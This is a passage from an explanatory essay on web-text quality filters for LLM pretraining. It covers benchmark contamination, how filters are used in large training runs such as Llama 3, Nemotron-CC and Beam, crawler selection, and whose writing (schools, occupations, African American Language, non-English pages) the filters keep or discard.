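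Leaked test questions are different from text that merely resembles an exam. If a model has read a test question and its answer, getting that question right is a sign of memory. A developer can find and delete many such copies. A model that has read a thousand other worked problems about electric circuits has learned something real about circuits, and has also become familiar with how exams phrase questions. Deleting the copies removes neither the knowledge nor the familiarity, and arguably nobody should want it to, since people also learn physics by working through problems.

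Godey and colleagues have some evidence that training on benchmark questions also helps a model on other benchmarks. They deliberately trained one version of their models on a mixture full of benchmark test sets. Its scores rose on those benchmarks and became competitive on benchmarks left out of the mixture, while the quality of its writing declined somewhat. A filter that favours pages in exam format might have a milder version of this effect even if no test questions leak into the training data, but nobody has measured how much of FineWeb-Edu's gain comes from it.

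### When exam scores choose the description

Suppose that there were no leaks at all. There would still be a problem with using exam scores to defend an educational description. A developer who tries several descriptions and keeps the winner is choosing:

*d*\* = the description *d* that maximizes *T*(model trained on the pages *d* selects)

*T* is the average exam score. If the developer then reports that *d*\* gets a high *T*, that follows from how *d*\* was chosen. It shows that *d*\* beat the alternatives on exams, but not whether exams were the right thing to measure.

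Luck makes the best of several runs look better than it really is, but this part of the worry is minor. If five settings were equally good and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score would be about 0.35 points too high on average. Luck can't explain the results of Kong and colleagues, who reported a gain of 2.8 points for their smaller model and found that all five retention rates they tried beat the full corpus.

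The larger worry, even with perfect measurements, is that a team's benchmark may reflect the same idea of quality as its filter. A rival team could define quality as usefulness for running a household, and test its models on questions about leaking taps, tax forms and feverish toddlers. Each team's filter would probably win on its own benchmark. Both teams could then publish a graph showing that their description finds high-quality text, and more benchmarks of the same two kinds would not settle which description was right. The Wikipedia-and-books filter showed a similar split when it came first on SuperGLUE and last in question answering.

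Good scores also don't show that a filter has picked the right pages, even by its own description, because very different selections can score alike, as the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers' selections did. Sachdeva and colleagues found the same with Ask-LLM's judges. The two largest T5 judges put only about 71% of pairs of pages in the same order (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.42), where chance would give 50%, yet their selections led to similar performance. A page's author therefore can't infer much from the filter's success, because the benchmark gain comes from the selection as a whole, and another judge might have achieved it without the same pages.

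The gains are real, and a filter that raises ARC scores by 11 points is excellent for a developer who wants a model that answers science questions. But the higher scores don't establish that the filter's standard describes good text in general.

### Checks that don't depend on exams

Developers do have a reply, which is that they can test a filter on things its description never mentioned.

Prediction of unseen text is the cheapest such test. The most telling result from Penedo and colleagues may be that FineWeb-Edu's model predicted program code better than FineWeb's did. Nothing in the primary-school prompt asks for code. The gain probably came from tutorials, but it is still a benefit that nobody wrote into the description. (The team deliberately left any overlap between training and test text in place, so some of these results may reflect pages the models had already read.)

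Measuring how well models predict text also requires choosing which text to test them on. The educational filter looks good on Wikipedia and bad on Reddit, so the average result depends on how much of each is included. A random sample of the web would be no more neutral, because it would favour the unfiltered model, which trained on that same mixture. Reporting each kind of text separately, as the FineWeb paper does, is more sensible because it lets readers decide which declines in performance matter to them.

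Practical tasks are a better check because they're closer to what people want from a model. Models trained on text selected by Ask-LLM wrote summaries that scored no better or worse, and their SQuAD scores rose by about a point. This is mildly reassuring, but scoring a news summary by its word overlap with a reference summary isn't a demanding test of writing.

The Gaperon project trained trial models of 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The two strongest results on a set of mostly science and common-sense tests came from the top 10% of pages by its general-quality classifier and from the pages in FineWeb-Edu. So a description of quality that never mentions students can also raise these scores. The finished models, trained on trillions of tokens, scored lower on benchmarks than others of their size. But when a language model compared their continuations of ordinary passages,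 the versions trained mostly on this high-quality text tended to come out ahead in both French and English.

Exam scores would not reveal this kind of difference, but it can't be credited to the filter alone. The competing models differed in their data, training methods and length of training, and Godey and colleagues list several choices of their own that may have lowered their benchmark results. In addition, one language model picked the training pages for clarity, coherence and grammar, and another judged the output. If both models favor the same kind of prose, their agreement is weak evidence that the output is better. Human readers judging the output for their own tasks would be a better test, but none of the four comparisons at the start of this section used human readers.

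## How are these filters used in the largest training runs?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) briefly describes how Meta used a written description of quality to help choose training text for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. Meta wrote down its quality requirements, had the chat version of Llama 2 decide which sample pages met them, and trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to score pages the same way. Meta also tried an older kind of filter based on a reference set, using a fastText classifier to identify text that Wikipedia might cite.

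Each Llama 3.1 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the method is practical at that scale. The report proves little else, because it omits the wording of the requirements, the threshold, the retention rate and the score of a model trained without the filter. Meta also says it was experimenting with these filters, so it's unclear how much of the final data went through them. A company with Meta's resources would presumably have dropped a filter that made its models worse in its own tests, but outsiders can't see those tests.

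### What developers publish

Such brief documentation is common. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, taken from a Stanford transparency index. The 14 releases that came with substantial access to training code and data met 16 criteria on average. The other 27, which offered little beyond the model's weights, met about five. Only 14 of those 27 earned credit for explaining the purpose of their data processing, ten for describing their methods, and six for describing their techniques.

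Newer releases are not more open. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The score for DeepSeek's models fell from 6 out of 24 to 3.

Llama 3.1 met all three of the audit's criteria on data processing, although Meta has never published its quality description, which matters most here. A missing mark means only that the documents gave too little detail, and the developer may still have filtered carefully. A language model proposed the marks. Both researchers then checked all of them, though the second reviewed the first's records instead of marking afresh. The audit covers only models that outsiders can download, so it excludes the main Claude, Gemini and GPT models.

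Marin is among the more open projects. In September 2026 it began training a 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Anyone can read its code and follow the run, including the experiments that set how often each kind of text appears in training. But Held reports that the pipeline started from 152 existing datasets, and that most of the text came from a handful of open-source laboratories. Any filters those laboratories had applied therefore also affected Marin's training data. In this way, a single description of quality can shape models whose developers did not choose it.

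### Too little text for a long run

The filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of the text they score. The remaining text is enough for a test model trained on 350 billion tokens, but the largest runs need far more. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post from the coding-model company Magic, lists 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, 20 trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 33 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

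The filtered collections also contain less unique text than their published totals suggest. Su and colleagues estimate that about 80% of both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM consists of near-duplicates, because the makers removed duplicates only within portions of the data. A long training run on either collection would repeat the same passages many times, and Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which returns from repeated text diminished after about four passes.

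They trained one model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 7.2 trillion came from their own web collection, Nemotron-CC. The last column below shows how many times a model would have to go through each collection to get that many tokens from it.

| Collection | Published size (trillions of tokens) | Size without near-duplicates | Passes needed for 7.2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | About 36 |
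| DCLM | 3.8 | 1.0 | About 7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4, plus 1.9 written by a language model | Just over 1 |

A lower threshold would give more text but also more unwanted pages, so Nvidia looked instead for good pages that the existing filters missed.

Its main change was to combine three classifiers: the one from DCLM and two trained to predict ratings of educational value from different models. Each classifier sorted all pages into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a page's final score was the highest of its three group numbers. A page therefore reached the top group if any classifier placed it in its best 5%. The classifiers' top choices overlapped so little that this group held 12.6% of the tokens.

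Su and colleagues then tested how training on text from each of the 20 score groups affected a model's performance. For each group, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through training and continued training it on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that group. They then merged the groups into five grades based on the results on nine tasks. Groups 12 to 17 all fell in the middle grade, which held 46% of the tokens. Within that range, a higher classifier score apparently made little difference to the trained model.

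Nvidia also found that steps before the classifier were losing good text. Switching to a different HTML text extractor yielded about 29% more tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 3 or higher. The usual rules about a page's surface features were removing 18% of such tokens, so Nvidia stopped applying them to high-scoring pages.

Finally, a 12-billion-parameter model rewrote some of the text, turning low-scoring pages into Wikipedia-style prose and high-scoring ones into summaries, lists of facts and question-and-answer pairs, including multiple-choice questions. This added nearly 1.9 trillion tokens.

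In the first set of tests, 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, 73% of them from the web collection under test:

| Web collection | MMLU | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all of it | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The third row matters most for long runs, because Nemotron-CC has over four times as much distinct original text as DCLM and the model trained on it did about as well. The fourth row is harder to interpret as a result about filtering. Nearly half of the high-quality part is machine-written questions and answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so practice with the format may account for some of the 5.6-point lead over DCLM.

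The model trained on 15 trillion tokens scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Its average over ten tasks was only half a point higher, and it did slightly worse on at least five of them. Meta and Nvidia used different data throughout and different training recipes, so the comparison shows that Nemotron-CC can support a competitive long run, but not how a model would have done after 15 trillion tokens with DCLM's stricter selection.

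*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes good pages lost for a different reason. Its filter selects factual documents, a narrower aim than general quality. A large language model labelled several hundred thousand pages, and the developers trained two classifiers on those labels, one with half a billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two had similar accuracy scores but ranked pages quite differently. Adding the pages that the larger one scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text. The developers now use classifiers that need less computation to reject only the clear failures, then run the large classifier on the rest. This keeps about 95% of the relevant pages and takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything.

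### Inside the filter for Beam

*AliceAI* says little about general web text, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers it in much more detail. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, 35% of them from English web pages.

Reflection's filter also uses a handwritten prompt, a judging model (identified only as "a strong LLM") that labelled several hundred thousand pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels. On a set of pages that people had picked and labelled, the judging model's agreement with their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.

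Written descriptions also influenced the simpler rules that ran before the classifier. For each type of content, Reflection had judging models rate thousands of random pages from 0 to 4, and then searched for rules about length, repetition and so on that removed the pages with low ratings. It compared candidate rules with this formula:

efficiency = (average rating of the text kept − average rating of all the text) / share of tokens removed

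A rule that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average rating from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1. A rule that removes pages at random has an efficiency of about 0. Before adopting a leading rule, staff looked at the pages it would remove, so the judge's ratings alone did not decide which rules were used. The rules still partly reflect a prompt that nobody outside the company can check.

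After Reflection removed duplicates, it had 47 trillion tokens of English web text. The rules cut this to 14.9 trillion, and the classifier cut it further to 6.7 trillion. The classifier kept 45% of the text it scored, compared with 9% for FineWeb-Edu, but only 14% of the deduplicated text passed both steps. Retention rates from different developers can't be compared without knowing what they had removed beforehand.

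Reflection had first tried the two best-known public classifiers on its labelled pages. It reports the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, which is 0.5 for guessing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier got 0.52, DCLM's 0.65 and Reflection's own 0.91. The pages were deliberately difficult, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, and Reflection decided which were good. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned to find material for schoolchildren, so its near-random score mostly shows that the two companies wanted different things.

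The training test is better evidence. Reflection trained models of several sizes on English web text that different classifiers had ranked, with higher-ranked text appearing more often, and measured how well each model predicted unseen web pages. It expressed the result as compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss / compute actually used

Its classifier scored 1.35 against a baseline of DCLM's classifier, which means a developer who used DCLM's ranking would need about 35% more compute to predict web text equally well. Reflection estimates that differences under 5% could be noise, and this one is far larger. The score compares two filters, so it doesn't directly show how either compares with using no filter.

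In the same report, Reflection found that larger models did better with a less strict filter. It divided its English web text into 20 tiers of equal size and tested how many of the top tiers to keep. The best number was three (15% of the text) for the smallest models and six (30%) for the largest ones tested. The final run would be much longer than any of these, so Reflection kept nine tiers (45%) and trained on the best text up to about twice.

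Small tests can easily fail to show this, because a short run ends before it has used all the best pages, so a strict filter appears to have no downside. Reflection corrected for that by shrinking the data along with the run, so that a small model repeated its text about as often as Beam would. Most published comparisons of filters do not describe such a correction. A threshold that performs best on a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters, as FineWeb-Edu's did, may well be too strict for a model like Beam.

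### One specification for extraction and filtering

GC-LLM, which Liang published in December 2026, applies a written description to more of the pipeline than any of these. The same model judges a page and extracts its text, so one document determines what counts as a good page and which parts of it are worth keeping.

Nvidia's experience suggests that the second decision matters. An ordinary extraction program can't distinguish chatter in the comments under a recipe from corrections to the oven temperature, whereas a language model can at least be instructed to check. But a model that writes text can also change it, and an altered date or a dropped "not" would be hard to spot among trillions of tokens.

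GC-LLM yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. The second figure is more informative because Nvidia built Nemotron-CC specifically to avoid wasting text, while DCLM's filter is so strict that almost any method meant for long training runs will yield more tokens.

Liang's paper reports tests of models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on two sets of evaluation texts. The models trained on GC-LLM's output had lower bits per byte than those trained on either rival's, by 12.9% in the best case. That is a big difference if it holds up. In Magic's own runs, roughly ten times as much training compute lowered bits per byte on unseen research papers by about 12%. This is only a rough comparison because the texts and models are different.

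Liang also built a version that needs less compute, for use on the whole web. It is a cascade of three small models: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a version of the language model BERT with 68 million. The cascade's decisions to keep or discard a page match the large model's 94.6% of the time.

How much these disagreements matter depends on the share of pages the large model keeps. Suppose they are evenly split, so that the cascade wrongly keeps 2.7% of all pages and wrongly discards another 2.7%. If the large model keeps half of all pages, it would have rejected about 5% of the pages the cascade keeps. If it keeps a tenth, it would have rejected 27% of them.

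Filtering with the cascade worked better than filtering with the large model it copies, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% on the two larger models trained. The most likely reason is that the cascade is fast enough to process many more pages, which gives the models more fresh text. Its scores may also rank pages more finely than a yes or a no. Closer agreement with the large model can't explain the improvement, since a perfect copy would only have equalled it.

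Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a collection of 17.1 trillion tokens, and released the code and the models. Atlantic-CC is nearly three times the size of Nemotron-CC and large enough for a training run as long as Llama 3.1's without repeating any data.

The size of the collection says nothing about how it performs in a run of that length. The largest model in the tests has 2.9 billion parameters. Even if it had read 100 tokens for every parameter, it would have seen 290 billion tokens, less than 2% of Atlantic-CC. The same gap between what a developer collects and what it tests appears elsewhere:

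| Work | Text in the collection or run | Largest model used to compare the data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | About 15 trillion tokens | No comparison in the report | Nothing |
| Su and colleagues | 6.3 trillion | 8 billion parameters | DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Llama 3.1 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 23.8 trillion, all sources | At most about 6 billion active parameters | DCLM's classifier |
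| Liang | 17.1 trillion | 2.9 billion parameters | DCLM and Nemotron-CC |

### The missing comparison

None of the four compares a full-size model trained on filtered text with an otherwise identical one trained without the filter, which would be the most direct test. The case for using these filters in the largest models relies on inference from smaller ones, such as the 1-billion to 7-billion-parameter models that Apple and Hugging Face tested.

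Cost is an obvious reason not to do a control run. Beam's pretraining took 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips a little under four weeks, or about 4 million GPU-hours. A control run would take about as many again to produce a model the company expects to be worse.

Developers test a change on small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to larger ones. This often works. Beam's final loss was close to what Reflection had predicted from models a fraction of its size. But that result supports the recipe as a whole, and the prediction could have been accurate even if Reflection had misjudged the filter's contribution. Magic also doesn't isolate the effect of its data. It says that its pretraining is more than ten times as efficient as that of leading open models, and attributes this to the multiplied effects of tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data curation,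 with no separate figure for the data.

Both companies also found that results from small models can be misleading. Magic reports that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Reflection got little useful signal from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, which is a reason to give the results from Liang's smallest model less weight than those from the other two.

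An advantage in a short training run may not last in a longer one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, distinguish data curation that raises the best performance a model can reach from curation that only gets it there sooner. They argue that if the unfiltered training text already matches what the developer wants the model to do well, selection can save time but cannot improve the end result. If the two differ, selection may improve it. They propose measuring the difference in advance by comparing the loss of a model trained on unfiltered text on its own training data with its loss on the target data.

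By this argument, the benefit of an educational filter depends on its purpose. A model meant to predict the web at large would only learn faster with the filter, and a run of 30 trillion tokens may be long enough for an unfiltered model to catch up. A lasting gain is possible on exam questions, because they are unlike most of the web. Reflection's 1.35 figure is a saving in compute on general web text, not evidence that an unfiltered Beam could never have performed as well.

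### Letting the filter steer the crawler

A filter can select only from pages that a crawler has collected. *AliceAI* reports what happened to useful factual pages among the top five retrieved web addresses. The crawler had never collected 41% of these pages, which is more than the 24% that a filter discarded from the raw collection. The other 35% were in the final training set.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) proposes using quality scores to decide what to crawl. Ostendorff works at the Common Crawl Foundation, whose crawler favours websites that are central in the network of links between sites. Centrality is a poor guide to quality as these classifiers measure it. With a budget of 10% of the pages, a crawler that visited the most central sites first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that visited sites at random,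 depending on the classifier. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each site would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

The alternative relies on pages from the same site tending to resemble each other. Across ten classifiers, 43% to 62% of the variation in scores was between sites. The crawler would fetch three pages from each site, score them, and use its remaining fetches on the sites with the best samples. Three pages are a rough guide, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the sample and the rest of the site. Even so, in simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, the method found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the number of fetches grew, because the choice of sites matters less when the crawler can fetch nearly everything.

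The simulations count pages and do not train models on them. Craw4LLM, a 2025 proposal that Ostendorff discusses, was tested by training models. It scores each page as it arrives and uses the scores to pick the next one. In a simulated crawl, models trained on the pages it picked reached 95% of the performance of models trained on an ideal selection, compared with 78% for a random crawl. But the crawler has to wait while the classifier processes every page, whereas Ostendorff's method needs only the samples.

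Either way, the classifier's quirks would carry over into the archive. The DCLM classifier, which was trained on English examples, gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site 0.0005. A crawler that followed those scores would prioritise sites in languages the classifier wasn't built to assess.

Large developers may already use filters like these. Hall (2026) says in *There is no posttraining data commons* that they have "seemingly" moved to their own crawlers, and they have little reason to publish how those crawlers select pages.

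A bad choice by a private crawler mostly harms its owner, but a bad choice by Common Crawl would affect the many people who start from its archive. Ostendorff found almost no relation between how thoroughly Common Crawl covers a site and how well the site's pages score (a correlation of −0.08 over 5.7 million sites), and estimates that each crawl misses tens of millions of high-quality pages. This is wasteful for a developer who shares the classifier's standard but useful for everyone else, because an archive gathered without regard to one description of quality can be filtered again under another. If the description had guided the crawl, a developer who later wanted hospital diaries or family recipes might find only three sample pages from each site that had them.

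## Whose writing is kept and whose is discarded?

When a filter discards nine pages in ten, it keeps some people's writing far more often than other people's. Most of the research on this concerns reference-set classifiers. Much less has been done on filters built from a written description, and the findings don't always agree.

A small difference in average scores is enough to produce a large difference in what survives. Suppose that a filter keeps 10% of one group's pages, and that another group's scores have the same spread but average half a standard deviation lower. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the second group's retention rate is:

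*r*₂ = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*₁) + *d*)

Here *r*₁ is the first group's retention rate, *d* is the gap in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. The threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the first group's average, so it is 1.78 above the second group's. About 3.7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

Someone who read a few pages from each group might not notice any difference. If we drew one page at random from each, the second group's page would have the higher score 36% of the time. Yet if the two groups had written equal numbers of pages, the second would supply only 27% of what the filter keeps. The gap also depends on how strict the filter is:

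| First group's pages kept | Second group's pages kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 |

A developer who raises the threshold therefore makes retention more unequal, even though no page's score has changed.

### School newspapers and "about" pages

Gururangan and colleagues ran their replica of GPT-3's filter on 910,000 newspaper articles that 1,410 US high schools published between 2010 and 2019. For 968 of the schools, they compared the newspaper's average score with official figures on the school and its area. School newspapers suit this comparison because they cover much the same topics everywhere (sports, films, school events), so differences in score are easier to connect with the place.

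Larger schools and schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was one point higher when the share of the county's population living in urban areas was 14 percentage points higher, the share of local adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, home values were twice as high, or the school was roughly four times as large. Together with a few other school traits, these factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

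No single factor looks alarming, but the effects add up. The regression implies a gap of about 13 points between a school in a wholly urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees, and a school a quarter of the size in a wholly rural county, where 15% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Under OpenAI's random selection rule, an article scoring 0.33 has about a 1% chance of being kept, and one scoring 0.20 has about half that chance. The rural students' articles could therefore be half as likely to reach the model.

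Subject matter had a larger effect on scores than the wealth of a student's town. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher, and those about sports scored about 25 points higher.

Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the filter's scores agreed with other judgements of merit. They found no significant difference in score between 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. On 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12). They depended much more on the essay question. Answers about whether advertisements oversell products scored about 69 points higher than answers about whether to travel in a group. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction.

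This filter learned from examples and gives higher scores to text that sounds like national news or Wikipedia, which is presumably why writing from urban, educated areas scores well. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from a written description, might also give a chatty restaurant review a low score, but nobody has shown that its scores rise with local house prices.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of authors in *AboutMe*, using the "about" pages on which people and organizations introduce themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with such a page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Five of the filters compare a page with a reference set, one applies Gopher's rules, and four check whether the page is in English, but none uses a written description of quality.

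For the reference-set filters, Lucy and colleagues looked at whose pages would be kept if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10%, and whose would be discarded if the developer removed only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every figure in this table would be about 10%.

| Reference set | Roles with the most pages in the top 10% | Roles with the most pages in the bottom 10% |
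|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Laureate 35%, soprano 33%, conductor 32% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20%, "momma" 20% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer 43%, game designer 39%, data scientist 35% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27%, realtor 26% |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37%, game designer 36% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24%, real estate agent 23% |
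| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30%, co-writer 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24%, crafter 24% |

Each filter's preferences closely resemble its examples. Wikipedia has many articles about sopranos, and Reddit's users share many links about games. Anyone who picks Reddit links as the standard in effect decides that a game developer's website is worth more than a home inspector's, though nobody at OpenAI made that decision deliberately. How the filter uses its examples also matters. Lucy and colleagues built a classifier and a perplexity filter from Wikipedia, and the two ranked topics quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.38).

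Money and status only partly explain the results. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five reference-set filters. But nearly every filter scored individuals higher than organizations, even within the same topic, though Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. They also found no significant relation between a country's scores and its gross domestic product. In regressions that included topic, location and type of author, many topics had larger effects than the other traits. This fits the school newspaper results, where writing about the election affected an article's score more than the school's neighborhood did.

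Location mattered most in the checks for English. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained two languages, and others were in English but full of product and place names that the detector misread. This also affects description-based filters, because developers usually run a language check first. FineWeb's pipeline includes one, so any English pages it wrongly removes never reach the educational classifier.

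Reviews of the field tend not to distinguish between kinds of filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) states that quality filters "often systematically exclude both communities and discursive topics" and cites *AboutMe*, which tested only filters built from examples, rules or language detection. The claim may well be true of filters based on a written description too, but showing that would require separate evidence.

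### What an educational description keeps

Some of that evidence comes from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which used distilled classifiers to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, personal blogs and comment sections. The paper then compared the pages picked by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from a description, with those picked by the DCLM classifier, which learned from examples.

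The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both raised the shares of politics, health, history, and science and technology, to varying degrees. Both also favored encyclopedia-like articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. But FineWeb-Edu changed the original mix of topics more, while DCLM kept far more writing about entertainment and games, and far more comment sections and creative writing.

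So the example-based filter was less likely to discard informal writing than the description-based one. This is easy to explain in hindsight, because DCLM's examples included friendly explanations from Reddit, while FineWeb-Edu's description specifies school lessons. A description can be narrower or broader than a set of examples, depending on what its author asks for.

Wettig and colleagues didn't classify pages by who wrote them. The most direct evidence of how a community's writing fares under a description of quality comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which searched 12 training collections for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. (In "he be driving", for instance, *be* marks a habitual action.) An automatic classifier labelled 0.03% of the documents in a sample of FineWeb as African American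 Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu (15,907 out of 1.8 billion).

The change in share gives a rough estimate of the group's relative chance of passing:

share after filtering / share before filtering = group's retention rate / overall retention rate

By this measure, a labelled document was only about a thirtieth as likely as the average document to get into FineWeb-Edu. Under the bell-curve assumption, with about 9% of all text kept, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between the average scores of labelled documents and all documents would produce this difference, so the two groups' scores could still overlap substantially.

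The labels are inaccurate. Three native speakers checked 1,054 labelled texts from the C4 collection and found features of the variety in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. The share was lowest among the texts with the highest confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which any quality filter ought to remove.

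Still, bad labels probably can't explain the whole drop. Suppose a quarter of the labelled documents in FineWeb are genuine. If the filter kept those at the average rate and removed every false match, the labelled share would fall only to a quarter of its original level. It fell to about a thirtieth. FineWeb's labels would have to be far worse than C4's for the genuine documents to have passed at the average rate.

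The figures mix the effects of dialect and genre. Much of the African American Language that Deas and colleagues found online consists of song lyrics and social media posts, which FineWeb-Edu's description would reject in any variety of English. Isolating the effect of dialect would require writing the same lesson in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with White Americans, then comparing the scores. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on texts in both varieties. Most filters were more likely to keep the mainstream texts, particularly when the African American Language texts were lyrics or social media posts.

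How quality filters affect stories is less clear. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) rated about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open training collection, on 12 features of storytelling, including how much a passage presents events from someone's perspective, how much conflict it has, and how firmly it places the reader in a time. They didn't test any quality filters, but they found that these features are unevenly spread across sources, topics and formats, and that developers neither measure nor allow for this when they choose data.

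Johnson and colleagues used the same 24 formats as Wettig and colleagues, so the two sets of results can be combined. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high on presenting events through a person's eyes. Tutorials scored high on concrete language but low on most other features. Wikipedia scored low on personal perspective and conflict, and high on placing events in time. FineWeb-Edu favors tutorials and encyclopedia-like articles, and keeps much less creative writing and fewer comment sections than DCLM. It therefore probably contains less text in which people describe what happened to them, though it may have plenty of dated historical events.

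This is only a guess about the pages themselves, because formats are a crude guide to narrative. Passages within a format varied almost as much in how story-like they were as passages in the whole collection (89% of the overall standard deviation, on average), and creative writing varied slightly more than the whole. FineWeb-Edu could be keeping the most story-like tutorials or the least. Johnson and colleagues' classifiers and FineWeb-Edu's are all public, so anyone could check by running them on the same passages. The *AboutMe* data is public too, and scoring its pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier would show how an educational description of quality rates home inspectors' pages.

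### An English standard for other languages

Most languages have few rated pages for training a filter, so developers are tempted to reuse ratings of English pages. Doing so may apply English speakers' idea of good writing to other languages. FineWeb-Edu's description of quality was written with school lessons in mind, but other countries have their own curricula and ways of explaining things.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* suggests that the worry may be overdone. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, had a language model translate about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages. The resulting filter can score pages in Basque, for example, by a standard first defined for English.

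The adapted filters matched a native filter, a multilingual one trained directly on text in each language. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 53.2 and 53.4 with the two adapted filters, 53.4 with the native filter, and 52.9 without any such filter. The researchers also tested the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter for cultural bias. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different countries' cultures, the score was 61.6% with the adapted filter and 61.4% with the native one. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, smaller models trained in Chinese, Japanese, French or Portuguese averaged 36.0% with the adapted filter and 35.3% with the native one.

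The paper concludes that adaptation doesn't introduce regional or cultural bias, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". Much of the original worry, however, was that the standard itself might be biased, and the test only checks whether translating and copying it adds bias. The paper calls FineWeb-Edu's prompt culture-neutral because it is about educational content, but cultures differ on what counts as educational.

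The test could miss a fair amount even on the narrower question. The 8-billion-parameter models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers applied the filters to a final 63 billion, about 0.7% of the total. That final stage did matter, since the CulturalBench score had been 57.6% before it, but a filter used from the start could have done much more harm. The results for individual countries are also too coarse to show much. The percentages for Brazil are consistent with a set of 25 questions and those for France with a set of 14, and if so, the native filter's seven-point lead on France amounts to one question.

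The "native" filter described in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) is also hardly an independent local standard, because its training examples include a multilingual version of MMLU, conversations between people and GPT-4, and questions from INCLUDE itself. In one way this makes the adapted filter's result more impressive, since it did about as well on INCLUDE as a filter trained on that benchmark's questions. But if both filters favored pages that resemble international exams, they would score about the same and the comparison would show no bias.

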